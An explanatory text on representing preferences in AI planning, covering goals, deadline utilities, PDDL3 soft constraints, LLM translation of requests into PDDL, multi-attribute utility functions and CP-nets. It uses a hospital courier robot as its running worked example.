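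A condition that fails the test may still reflect a real preference. The designer can build the exception into the goal, as in "not out in the rain without a coat". She can look for the reason behind the condition, which here is staying dry. Or she can make the preference conditional on being in the rain, as in a conditional preference network.

Poole and Mackworth's delivery robot can wear protective pads, which make a trip with an accident less bad but a trip without one slightly worse. Wearing pads is therefore not a goal, although it is part of the best plan. If a designer enters it as a goal, the robot will still put on pads after a new floor has made accidents almost impossible.

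### Why achieving a goal can make things worse

A plan that achieves a goal can be worse than one that doesn't. Suppose a robot delivers a sample to a ward, which gives a usable sample utility 1 if it arrives on time and 0.9 if it arrives late, and a spoiled sample 0.1 if on time and 0 if late. Arriving on time is a goal because it is better whether or not the sample is spoiled. If the robot drives fast, it always arrives on time but spoils the sample 30% of the time. If it drives slowly, it always arrives late but never spoils the sample. Driving slowly therefore has the higher expected utility, 0.9 compared with 0.73.

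EU(fast) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73

EU(slow) = 0.9

Driving fast achieves the goal with certainty but lowers expected utility by 0.17. The definition compares outcomes that differ only in when the sample arrives, but driving speed also affects whether it is spoiled. Wellman and Doyle point out more generally that a goal can do harm through its logical or probabilistic connections to other attributes. The ward's preference for prompt samples was sound, but the robot also needed the belief that speed spoils them.

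Subgoals cause a related problem. A planner with the goal "A and B" commonly splits it into A and B and works on each, but neither part need be desirable by itself. Doyle and colleagues give an ordering with this property, and it fits the courier well. Let A be "the robot is at the ward" and B be "the sample is out of the fridge". The staff rank the four combinations like this, from best to worst:

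1. The robot is there and the sample is out.
2. The robot is elsewhere and the sample is in the fridge.
3. The robot is there and the sample is in the fridge, so it has made a wasted trip.
4. The robot is elsewhere and the sample is out, getting warm.

"A and B" is a goal here, but A is not, because sending the robot makes things worse if the sample stays in the fridge. B is not a goal either. If a planner gets the sample out and then finds that the robot has broken down, it has achieved half its subgoals but left the ward worse off than if it had done nothing. Planners can still use subgoals as steps in a method, since they are often the only practical way to find a plan, but a program shouldn't value a subgoal as if somebody wanted it for its own sake.

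### Partly met goals and deadlines

Haddawy and Hanks try to keep the computational benefits of goals while allowing for degrees of success. They give each goal its own utility function and combine these functions with a utility for resources such as fuel. Combining them requires assumptions about independence between attributes. The planner still has an explicit representation of the conditions it should bring about.

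For a goal that can be partly met, the designer lists the grades of success and gives each a utility. One of their examples is the goal of having block B on top of a red block:

| Result | Utility |
|---|---|
| B is not on anything | 0 |
| B is on something that isn't red | 0.7 |
| B is on something red | 1 |

The 0.7 means the same as the courier's L, with complete success and complete failure as the ends of the scale. Some goals allow no partial success. If a truck must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., and loading it without fuelling it is useless, the only utilities are 0 and 1.

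Deadlines need a utility that depends on time. Haddawy and Hanks define a deadline goal by what should be true, the earliest time at which achieving it has any value, and a horizon after which achieving it is worth nothing. For a single delivery, a designer can simply ask for the utility of each arrival time. Suppose the laboratory starts its tests at 10:00 and cannot use the courier's sample after 10:40, and that the sample's utility falls in a straight line between those times. If the sample is m minutes late, then

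u(m) = 1 − m/40 for m from 0 to 40

A long route that is always 16 minutes late has utility 0.6, which is L for the urgent ward. If the horizon were 160 minutes away, the same delay would have utility 0.9, which is L for the routine ward.

The function also shows that L combined a preference with a belief about the building, that "late" meant 16 minutes late. If a faster lift cuts the delay to 4 minutes, the urgent ward's utility for the long route rises to 0.9, above the short route's 0.85. The robot should then switch to the long route, even though the ward's preferences about delays haven't changed. A designer who had stored only L = 0.6 would have to notice the shorter delay and ask the staff for a new value.

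Deliveries that arrive in several parts need a longer formula. In an example from Haddawy and Hanks, the goal is to deliver four tons of tomatoes, and their value falls over 40 one-minute steps that start at the deadline. If aᵢ is the number of tons delivered at step i, the utility is

U = Σ kᵢ × 10aᵢ, where kᵢ = (41 − i)/820

The weights kᵢ add up to 1 and fall steadily, so a ton at step 1 counts 40 times as much as a ton at step 40. They come from the decision maker's answers to questions about gambles. In the example, the decision maker is indifferent between a delivery of 0.1 tons at step 1 only and a gamble that delivers 0.1 tons at every step with probability 2/41 and nothing otherwise, so k₁ is 2/41. Deliveries stop counting once the total reaches four tons, so that unwanted tomatoes add no value.

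The formula can then compare two plans:

| Plan | Possible history | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | one ton at step 1 and one at step 2 | 0.5 | 39.5/41 |
| P1 | two tons at step 1 | 0.5 | 40/41 |
| P2 | two tons at step 2 | 0.6 | 39/41 |
| P2 | two tons at step 1 | 0.4 | 40/41 |

P1 is slightly better than P2, with an expected utility of 39.75/41 compared with 39.4/41. Under the yes-or-no goal "deliver four tons by the deadline", both plans would fail, because each delivers only two.

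### Preferences over histories in PDDL3

The final situation is not enough to tell whether some preferences were satisfied. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of keeping a temperature between 65 and 75 degrees from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. A thermometer reading at 5 p.m. does not show whether the plan succeeded.

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998, is the standard language for planning problems. A domain file describes the available actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial facts and the goal. In *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2005) extended the language for a 2006 planning competition. PDDL3 lets a designer set conditions on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. "Always" requires a condition to hold in every state, "sometime" in at least one, and "within 20" at some point in the first 20 units of time.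 "Sometime-before" requires one condition to hold before another.

Any of these conditions can be hard or soft. A plan that breaks a hard condition is invalid. A plan that breaks a soft one, which PDDL3 labels a preference, is still valid but pays a penalty. Here is a specification for the courier:

```
(:goal (and (at sample laboratory)
            (preference docked (at robot charger))))
(:constraints (and
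   (preference cool   (always (cool sample)))
   (preference prompt (within 20 (at sample laboratory)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 10 (is-violated cool))
                     (* 5 (is-violated prompt))
                     (is-violated docked)))
```

The sample must end up at the laboratory. The staff would also like the sample to stay cool and arrive within 20 minutes, and the robot to finish at its charger. Violating these preferences adds penalties of 10, 5 and 1, respectively. A plan that goes through a hot plant room delivers the sample on time but warm and leaves the robot away from its charger, so it scores 10 + 1 = 11. A plan that uses a cool corridor takes 25 minutes and also leaves the robot away from its charger, so it scores 5 + 1 = 6. The planner should use the cool corridor because lower scores are better. The weights and scores match those in an example about a truck and its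 packages in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006).

Small differences in wording can change what a specification means. If a robot carries five samples, a designer can write one preference that all of them stay cool, or a separate preference for each. If each violated preference adds a penalty of 10 and three samples get warm, the total penalty is 10 in the first case and 30 in the second.

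PDDL3 also has no degrees of violation, so arriving one minute late incurs the same penalty as arriving an hour late. A designer can work around this by setting several deadlines, each with its own penalty, but the total penalty then rises in steps rather than in a straight line like the courier's. Gerevini and Long suggest a possible extension that would count the length of the delay.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. To make one preference always outweigh travel time, its penalty must exceed the longest possible travel time, which the designer may not know. Gerevini and Long avoid this by replacing the time t with 1 − 1/t, which stays below 1 however long the journey takes. A penalty of 1 is then enough, provided that t is at least 1.

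Treating these scores as utilities without further checking would also be a mistake. PDDL3 assumes that the planner knows what each action will do, so the scores only have to put plans in the right order. If actions can fail, the distances between scores matter too. The weights 10 and 5 then imply that a 50% chance of a warm sample is as bad as a sample that is certain to be late, and the staff may not agree with that.

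PDDL3 lets designers put preferences and facts in the same file. The domain file can include hard constraints for legal requirements or operating procedures that are not physical limits. For example, a hospital's ban on robots in the maternity ward could appear in the same file as the fact that the robot cannot climb stairs. The constraints have their own field, so a reader can still tell them apart from the facts.

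An ordinary planner can sometimes handle preferences over histories. A designer can add a fact such as "the sample has been warm", which becomes true when the sample warms up and never becomes false again. The final state then contains everything needed to evaluate the preference. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) develops a method for translating a problem with soft preferences over histories into one without them. Rewards that depend on history raise the same issue in Markov decision processes. Adding facts about the past enlarges the set of states, so it makes sense to record only the parts of the history that the preferences depend on.

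### From plain requests to formal goals

A language model can write PDDL for nurses, who do not write it themselves. The main danger is that a planner will accept and achieve a goal that differs from what the nurse wanted.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark that separates these possibilities. It has 145,918 descriptions of problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, each with a correct PDDL file. The researchers checked whether a model's file parsed, whether any plan could solve it, and whether it described the same problem as the correct file. Different files can describe the same problem, so their program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, fills in whatever the goal leaves implicit, and tests whether the graphs match.

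Of the files that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model the researchers trained for the task got 34.2% correct. Not every incorrect file came from misunderstanding the request. The models often added object types that the domain didn't use, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. The models also had to write down the initial situation, so some errors may have been in the description of the world rather than in the goal.

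Later models have done much better on a narrower task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models from 2025 to write only the goal for each of 90 requests, mostly for testing video games. Half of the requests had no correct translation, and for those the right answer was to say so. The models got between 92% and 96% right, and only one of their 540 answers had invalid syntax. The most common error, made 18 times in 270 opportunities, was to produce a goal for a request that had no correct translation. This error is serious because a planner will pursue the wrong goal without warning.

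The scores are not directly comparable with Planetarium's because the task, prompts and models differ. The researchers also work for a planning company, wrote the prompt through trial and error, and collected the requests from their colleagues. Still, syntax no longer seems to be the main difficulty.

Balyo and colleagues class a request to collect 40,000 resources "as fast as possible" as translatable. But the models had to reply with only a goal, which a plan either meets or doesn't, so a translation can count as correct even though it drops the preference for speed. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they can't express that preference in this format either. The researchers class "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay" as untranslatable, but only because they used an older form of PDDL. PDDL3 can express the deadline with "within".

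*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists undeclared objects, misused predicates and missing initial facts as errors that a planner reliably exposes. A wrong but achievable goal is harder to catch, because the planner still finds a plan for it. *PDDL-ART* (2026), a system for robots that handle objects, therefore checks separately whether a file parses, whether a plan exists, whether the initial facts match the camera's view, and whether the plan fits the intended task.

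Another approach is to have a model compare the file with the original request. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) instructs the reviewing model to give the exact location of each error, whether in the objects, the initial facts or the goal. If a request is ambiguous, the model should prefer the reading that a planner can execute, unless the wording clearly rules it out. That rule is sensible for repairing files, but the existence of a plan is weak evidence of what the person wanted.

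A new domain has no reference answer, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so somebody has to ask the person who made the request. Suppose a nurse says, "Get this to the lab, quickly if you can, and keep it cool," and the model writes `(at sample laboratory)`. The file parses and a planner can solve it. A designer can test the goal by finding two plans that achieve it, such as a quick trip through the plant room and a slow one along the cool corridor, and asking the nurse whether she minds which one the robot takes. If she does, the goal is missing one of her preferences.

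## Building a utility function over several attributes

The courier started with three outcomes, so its designer had to ask the staff for only one number, L. The number of utilities needed grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the sample is on time, cool and correctly labelled, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outcomes. The choice of scale and zero point fixes two of the utilities, which leaves 1,022 for somebody to supply. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) gives the example of a catalogue of digital cameras with tens of features. Nobody can compare all the possible combinations of that many features, and many programs could not store the results.

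Even a single comparison can be hard when the options differ in many attributes. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, point out that a buyer can easily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but struggles if they also differ in processor, disk, screen, memory and price.

Multi-attribute utility theory reduces both difficulties by building the utility of an outcome from smaller functions that each cover one or a few attributes. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out much of the theory in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The theory offers several ways to combine these functions, each correct only for people whose preferences meet a particular independence condition.

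### Adding up the attributes

The simplest combination is the additive form:

u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each function uᵢ runs from 0 at the attribute's worst level to 1 at its best. The weight kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and all the others at their worst. The weights add up to 1, so a designer with ten yes-or-no attributes needs to specify only nine numbers.

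The additive form is correct if and only if the attributes are additively independent. This means the person's preferences among lotteries depend only on how likely each level of each attribute is, not on which levels occur together.

Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering course slides based on Keeney and Raiffa's book, gives a test for two attributes. Suppose a ward cares whether its sample arrives on time and whether it stays cool. The designer offers the staff two lotteries:

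- Lottery A gives a 50% chance of a sample that is on time and cool, and a 50% chance of one that is late and warm.
- Lottery B gives a 50% chance of a sample that is on time but warm, and a 50% chance of one that is late but cool.

Both lotteries give a 50% chance of being on time and a 50% chance of staying cool. They differ only in whether the two occur together, so staff with additive preferences must find them equally good.

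Let a prompt, cool sample have utility 1 and a late, warm one utility 0. Suppose the staff give a prompt, warm sample 0.5 and a late, cool one 0.3. (The 0.3 is not comparable with L, because L was measured on a scale where 0 meant a lost sample.) Then

EU(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

EU(B) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4

The staff prefer A, so additivity fails. The failure also appears in the weights, since 0.5 and 0.3 add up to only 0.8. Being on time is worth 0.5 if the sample is warm but 0.7 if it is cool, so no single weight can express both.

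If the attributes have more than two levels, the two lotteries must be equally good for intermediate levels too. Testing every combination would be tedious, but according to *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997), two judgements about trade-offs are enough to decide whether a multiplicative utility function is additive, however many attributes it has.

### When attributes interact

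The multiplicative form allows attributes to interact. For two attributes, it is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K k₁k₂u₁u₂

The constant K follows from the weights, because the best outcome must have utility 1:

K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂) = (1 − 0.5 − 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3) = 4/3

The last term therefore adds 4/3 × 0.15 = 0.2 when the sample is both on time and cool. With more attributes the formula is easier to write as a product:

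1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

We can find K by putting every attribute at its best level, which makes u and every uᵢ equal to 1. Ten yes-or-no attributes need ten weights, only one more than the additive form needs.

The multiplicative form depends on a weaker condition called utility independence. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, developed this condition from an earlier idea about attitudes to risk. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences among lotteries over it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. The multiplicative form requires every group of attributes, including each single attribute, to be utility independent of the rest. If this holds, the utility function is multiplicative, or additive when K is 0.

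Panchal uses an example about fire engines to show how to test for utility independence. Suppose the second ladder truck always arrives after six minutes, and the first is equally likely to arrive after one minute or five. The analyst asks a fire officer which certain arrival time for the first truck would be just as good as this gamble, then repeats the question with the second truck arriving after eight minutes. If the first truck's arrival time is utility independent of the second's, the officer should give the same answer both times.

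The fire example also shows attributes that can partly replace each other. Each truck's utility runs from 0 for an immediate arrival down to −1 for a very late one, and the combined utility is

u = 0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂

The second truck's utility has a weight of 0.19 if the first truck arrives immediately and 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34 if the first truck is as late as possible. A second truck is therefore more valuable when the first is slow, and economists call such attributes substitutes. The courier's attributes are complements, since being on time is worth more when the sample is cool.

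With ten attributes, testing every group of them would take hundreds of checks, but most are unnecessary. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* proves that *n* assumptions are enough to establish that a utility function over *n* attributes is either multiplicative or additive. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or lotteries over a single attribute, so a decision maker has a reasonable chance of judging whether it holds. The paper applies the method to a six-attribute problem about developing Mexico City's airport.

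If each attribute is utility independent only on its own, the utility function is guaranteed only a multilinear form, which can need a separate constant for every group of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,023 such groups, so this form can need as many numbers as assigning a utility to each outcome directly.

If each plan's outcome is known exactly, a sum can be enough to rank plans even when additivity fails. When K is positive, taking the logarithm of the multiplicative formula gives a sum with one term per attribute, which ranks definite outcomes in the same order as the original utilities. The sum doesn't preserve the differences between those utilities, so the planner can't use it to compare lotteries.

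### Adding up overlapping groups

Often only a few attributes interact. Suppose the ward also wants the robot to warn the laboratory about delays. A warning is useful mainly when the sample is late, so it interacts with arrival time. But once the arrival time is fixed, the staff do not care whether warnings tend to go with cool samples or warm ones. The utility can then be a sum of two tables that share an attribute:

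u = f(cool, on time) + g(on time, warned)

A generalised additive utility function is a sum of functions, one for each group of attributes. Peter Fishburn proved that a person's utility function has this form if and only if their preferences satisfy generalised additive independence (GAI). GAI requires the person to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group. If each group contains one attribute, the result is the ordinary additive form. If one group contains every attribute, the function needs no special structure.

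Suppose the interactions among ten yes-or-no attributes fall into the groups {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {5,6,7}, {7,8,9} and {9,10}. Each group of three needs a table with 2³ = 8 entries and the pair needs one with 4, so the total is 4 × 8 + 4 = 36 entries instead of 1,024. The reduction is much larger if attributes have more levels. With five levels each, there are 9,765,625 outcomes but only 4 × 125 + 25 = 525 entries.

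A designer can't fill in these entries one at a time, because an entry has no meaning by itself. Braziunas and Boutilier, in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, show that utility can "flow" between tables through a shared attribute. Suppose f is 10 for a cool sample that is on time and 5 for a cool sample that is late. We can subtract 5 from every on-time entry of f and add 5 to every late entry, then do the reverse in g. No outcome's total utility has changed, but f is now 5 for the on-time sample and 10 for the late one, so someone who read f alone would conclude that the ward prefers late samples.

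The designer can avoid this problem by using the utilities of complete outcomes, which do have a fixed meaning. She chooses a default level for each attribute, here warm, late and not warned. The utility of any outcome is then

u(c, t, w) = u(c, t, not warned) + u(warm, t, w) − u(warm, t, not warned)

where c, t and w are the levels for temperature, arrival time and warning. The first two terms both include the value of the arrival time, so the third subtracts it once.

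The ten-attribute example also requires fewer than 36 answers because of the flow between tables. Each of the four shared attributes has two levels, which leaves 36 − 4 × 2 = 28 independent numbers. The scale and zero point fix two more, so the staff have to supply 26 numbers instead of 1,022.

### Reading the groups from a graph

Someone still has to work out which attributes belong in each group. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) does this with a diagram that has a point for each attribute. A line joins two points if the person cares which levels of those two attributes occur together when everything else stays fixed.

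In the courier's graph, a line joins "cool" to "on time" and another joins "on time" to "warned". Every path between "cool" and "warned" passes through "on time", so these two attributes are additively independent once the arrival time is fixed. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence, and they prove that every utility function has a graph that shows all its independencies of this kind and no others.

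To find the terms of the utility function, the designer looks for the largest sets of points that are all joined to one another. The courier's graph has two such sets, {cool, on time} and {on time, warned}, and each gets a table. In the ten-attribute example, each group of three appears as a triangle and the final pair as a single line. The designer needs to identify only 13 interacting pairs out of 45.

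The lines in the utility graph represent preferences, not beliefs. Samples carried through the hot plant room may arrive promptly but warm, so arrival time and temperature are correlated in the planner's probabilities. The designer should still draw a line between them only if the staff care about the combination of the two, as they did when they preferred lottery A to lottery B.

The graph can miss useful structure. Suppose the utility of three attributes is f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z). Every pair interacts, so the graph is a triangle and suggests one table for all three. If each attribute has ten levels, that table has 1,000 entries, although three tables with 100 entries each would be enough. The GAI condition covers this case, but Bacchus and Grove doubt that people could discover such a condition directly. They think designers will still need the simpler judgements that the graph records.

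Splitting a utility function into a sum also makes plans quicker to evaluate. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the planner needs only the probabilities of combinations within each group. For the ten attributes, it can add the results of five small calculations instead of averaging over 1,024 outcomes. If the belief network that supplies the probabilities already handles the same attributes together, calculating the expected utility takes little extra work. The multiplicative form is just as easy to write down, but its computational advantage isn't as clear.

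In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, Shoham (1997) uses a different kind of graph, the utility network. It has arrows, like a belief network, and they show what a person wants each thing for. In one example, an arrow runs from a love of art to visiting a museum, because the person values the visit as a way to enjoy art. The same person wants money partly to buy a motorcycle and partly to buy a painting, so arrows run from the motorcycle and the painting to money.

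Shoham's networks treat utility as a fixed total that a person divides among yes-or-no "factors", much as probability is divided among possible events. Suppose someone gets 0.1 of his satisfaction from a Rolls-Royce, 0.2 from a Maserati and 0.7 from a Ford. If we learn that he gets no pleasure from British cars, the Ford's share becomes 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. Here we condition on new information about what he wants, whereas most utility theory conditions on facts about the world, for example by asking how much a diner wants beef if the starter was salmon.

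Any utility function can be rewritten in terms of factors, but this may take almost as many factors as there are outcomes. Shoham also admits that he does not know whether people will find factors intuitive. For evaluating the courier's plans, Bacchus and Grove's graph seems more useful because it leads directly to a smaller set of tables. Shoham's arrows are a good way to check why each attribute is on the list. If the ward wants samples on time only so that patients get early diagnoses, an arrow would connect the two and show the designer that they may not be separate concerns.

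### Modular utilities in planners

The tables so far assume that the designer knows all the relevant attributes in advance, but a general-purpose planner may need different attributes for different problems. In *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Wellman and Doyle (1992) give the example of a military transport planner that might first consider only the cost of an operation and whether it moves the required cargo, but may later have to consider delays, vehicles, crews and safety. They propose storing utility functions for small groups of attributes and combining the relevant ones for each decision. Planners already build plans from actions whose effects are described separately, and this method would build utility functions in a similar way.

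Many planners of the time had a rough version of this idea. Their builders gave each goal a value, each action a cost and each missed target a penalty, and the planner subtracted the costs and penalties from the values. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that such scores can work well in a particular system. But the scores usually lack a precise meaning, so a designer cannot judge whether they are coherent or will suit another problem.

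Wellman and Doyle argue that giving an attribute its own utility function assumes that the attribute is utility independent of the rest. The protective pads on Poole and Mackworth's robot don't meet this condition, so they can't have their own utility function.

A few of these assumptions can imply many others. In the transport example, the designer supplies one function for expenses and delays, and another for expenses and three kinds of resources. The two groups overlap in expenses. By a theorem that W. M. Gorman published in 1968, expenses, delays and the set of resources must then each be utility independent too. Repeating this reasoning for all seven attributes gives a unique tree:

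- The overall utility combines bulk cargo, safety and a joint utility for everything else.
- The joint utility combines expenses, delays and resources in multiplicative form.
- The utility of resources combines crews with a single function for vehicles and facilities, which the designer has not separated.

The tree specifies which formula the planner uses at each level, whereas the old scores were simple sums. It doesn't supply all the numbers, and the designer's assumptions may still be wrong. Wellman and Doyle allow that a planner might combine utilities in ways the theory doesn't justify if the saving in computation outweighs the errors. This is reasonable when the best plan is much better than the others, but the designer has to know roughly how large the errors are.

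### Common faults and how they affect plans

Braziunas and Boutilier call additive utilities by far the most common in practice, and *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) still starts from a weighted sum. It finds the unknown weights by asking people to compare pairs of products. A weighted sum gives an answer even if the weights are meaningless, so a designer may not notice a mistake until they see the plans.

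A common mistake is to set weights without stating the attributes' ranges. A weight measures the value of moving from an attribute's worst level to its best, so "delay matters more than temperature" has no definite meaning until we know how much delay and how many degrees. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) calls the weights "scaling constants" for functions that run from the least to the most desirable level. This is more helpful than saying that weights show each attribute's significance, which is how *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes them and how many people think of them.

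Suppose a ward minds every minute of delay equally and every degree of warming equally. Delays range from 0 to 40 minutes with weight 0.6, and warming ranges from 0 to 10 degrees with weight 0.4. The robot can go through the plant room, which warms the sample by 5 degrees without delaying it, or along the cool corridor, which delays it by 16 minutes without warming it. A third route then becomes available that takes 160 minutes longer than the quickest. The program resets the delay range to 0 to 160 but keeps the old weights:

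| Delay range | Plant room | Cool corridor | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 minutes | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 | plant room |
| 0 to 160 minutes | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 | cool corridor |

The robot changes its choice because of a route it would never take. Each minute of delay used to lower utility by 0.6/40 = 0.015 and now lowers it by a quarter of that, although the staff mind delays as much as before. If a bad new option changes the order of the old ones, the designer should suspect this fault. She can prevent it by storing the range with each weight and recalculating the weights whenever a range changes. Here the ratio of the delay weight to the warming weight should rise from 1.5 to 6, which ranks the plant room first again.

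Another mistake is to count the same concern twice. Suppose being on time deserves a weight of 0.4 and staying cool 0.6, so the robot should choose a late, cool sample over a prompt, warm one. The designer adds "the doctor gets the result promptly" to the list and also gives it 0.4. If the ward wants prompt samples only so that the doctor gets prompt results, promptness now counts for 0.8 and coolness for 0.6, so the robot rushes and delivers warm samples. Rescaling the three weights to add up to 1 doesn't help, because it leaves their ratios unchanged.

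This mistake would be easy to make in the fire example. The department wants to reduce deaths, injuries, property damage and anxiety, and Panchal notes that response times are stand-ins for these objectives. An analyst who included both response times and property damage would count some of the benefit of a quick response twice. To check for duplicates, the designer can ask whether anyone would still care about one attribute if the other were held fixed.

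Risk is also easy to count twice. For the ward with L = 0.75, the short route is better, with a score of 0.85. If the designer also subtracts the 0.15 chance of loss because the route is "risky", the score drops to 0.70 and the robot takes the long route, even though the probabilities already account for the danger. A planner with this fault looks too cautious, and someone might wrongly try to fix it by lowering its estimate of the risk.

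Designers also assume additivity without testing it. Pigozzi and colleagues say that the conditions for adding up values are "not naturally met", and *DCZNMaker* (2024), a paper about a web tool for such calculations, warns that assuming independence can give inaccurate results. The ward's weights of 0.5 and 0.3 add up to 0.8, which should have warned the designer that the attributes interact. If she instead divides both by 0.8 to make them add up to 1, she hides the problem:

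| Outcome | Staff's utility | Additive utility after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| On time and cool | 1 | 1 |
| On time but warm | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Late but cool | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Late and warm | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one plan is certain to deliver a prompt, warm sample, while another has a 55% chance of delivering a prompt, cool sample and a 45% chance of delivering a late, warm one. The staff prefer the second plan, which has an expected utility of 0.55 for them, compared with 0.5 for the first. The additive planner chooses the first because it calculates expected utilities of 0.625 for the first and 0.55 for the second. When attributes are complements, an additive planner too readily accepts outcomes that are good on only one of them.

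With substitutes, an additive planner makes the opposite error. Suppose a nurse has two tubes of the same patient's blood, and either one is almost enough for the tests. Delivering one tube has utility 0.9 and delivering both has utility 1. The robot can take one tube by a safe route or both by a route with a 15% chance of losing them. It should take one tube, since that has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.85 for taking both. An additive planner that gives each tube a weight of 0.5 values one tube at only 0.5, so it takes both by the risky route.

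When attributes interact, a designer can sometimes choose better attributes instead of a more complicated formula, as Panchal suggests. For the two tubes, the attribute "the laboratory has enough blood for the tests" may cover nearly everything the nurse cares about. Otherwise, the designer can put the interacting attributes in one table and keep adding up the utilities of the rest.

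## Recording preferences as comparisons and statements

A utility function needs numbers, and people often can't supply them. A nurse can explain that she wants samples on time, but she may have no answer when a designer asks what odds of getting a prompt sample rather than losing it would be exactly as good as getting a late one. Pigozzi and colleagues list the difficulty of such questions among the drawbacks of the classical methods, and add that the precision these methods achieve is often unnecessary. In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) points out that building a full numerical scale can take at least one question per possible situation, and that somebody has to be available to answer them.

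Comparisons are enough when the planner knows what each action will do, as PDDL3 assumes. They can also be enough for a single risky choice. If the staff say they would rather have a late sample than an 85% chance of a prompt one and a 15% chance of a lost one, the courier should take the long route, and the planner doesn't need to know L. But that comparison may no longer decide the choice if the chance of a fall changes, so a designer who expects the risks to change should ask for numbers such as L.

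### Conditional preference networks

People often state preferences that depend on something else, such as which wine to drink with which dish. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records these preferences in a diagram. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) describes the method in detail. For each attribute, the designer asks which other attributes affect the person's preference between its values. Those attributes are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the child. The person then ranks the child's values for every combination of the parents' values. Each ranking holds with everything else equal, like the goals that Wellman and Doyle defined.

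Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. Her network has one arrow, from main course to wine:

| Attribute | Parent | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |

Three comparisons put all four meals in order:

1. Fish with white beats fish with red, because she prefers white with fish.
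2. Fish with red beats meat with red, because the wine is the same and she prefers fish.
3. Meat with red beats meat with white, because she prefers red with meat.

The order is therefore fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white. The diner was never asked to compare fish with the wrong wine to meat with the right one, but "fish over meat, everything else equal" also covers meals with red wine, so the fish is better. In any CP-net, a worse value for a parent is worse than a worse value for one of its children.

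A designer should check this consequence with the person, because it may be false. If the diner would rather have meat than fish when the wine is red, her preference between main courses depends on the wine. Her preference between wines already depends on the main course, so the arrows now form a cycle. The simplest fix is to replace the two attributes with one, "the meal", and have her rank its four values directly.

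Most networks leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. If a ward prefers prompt samples whatever their temperature, and cool samples whether they are prompt or late, the network does not rank a prompt, warm sample against a late, cool one. But a network can be much smaller than a full list of outcomes. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 outcomes, while an acyclic network for them needs at most 35 rankings if no attribute has more than two parents.

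### Finding the best outcome

When a network has no cycles, some ranking of the outcomes always fits it, and a short procedure finds the best one:

1. List the attributes so that each comes after its parents.
2. Fix the value of any attribute that the planner cannot change.
3. Go down the list and give each remaining attribute the value that the person ranks highest, given the values of its parents.

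This takes time proportional to the number of attributes. If the restaurant has run out of fish, the procedure picks meat and then red wine. If the restaurant has only red wine left, the result is fish with red wine.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses the procedure to lay out medical records. A physician states how she wants to present each part of the record, given how the program presents the others. At first, the program hides the CT scan, so it shows the X-ray with its regions marked out. If a reader then zooms in on one corner of the scan, the program treats that choice as fixed, runs the procedure again, and shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the physician's notes.

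A courier can rarely set attributes one at a time like this. Its routes allow only certain combinations, such as prompt and warm delivery through the plant room or late and cool delivery along the corridor. The planner then has to compare particular outcomes, which can be much harder than finding the best one.

### Why comparing two outcomes can be hard

To show that one outcome is better than another, a program can start from the worse one and change one attribute at a time. Each change must be to a value that the person ranks higher, given the current values of the attribute's parents. Starting from meat with red wine, the program can change the main course to fish, then the wine to white. In an acyclic network, one outcome is provably better than another exactly when such a sequence leads from the worse one to the better one.

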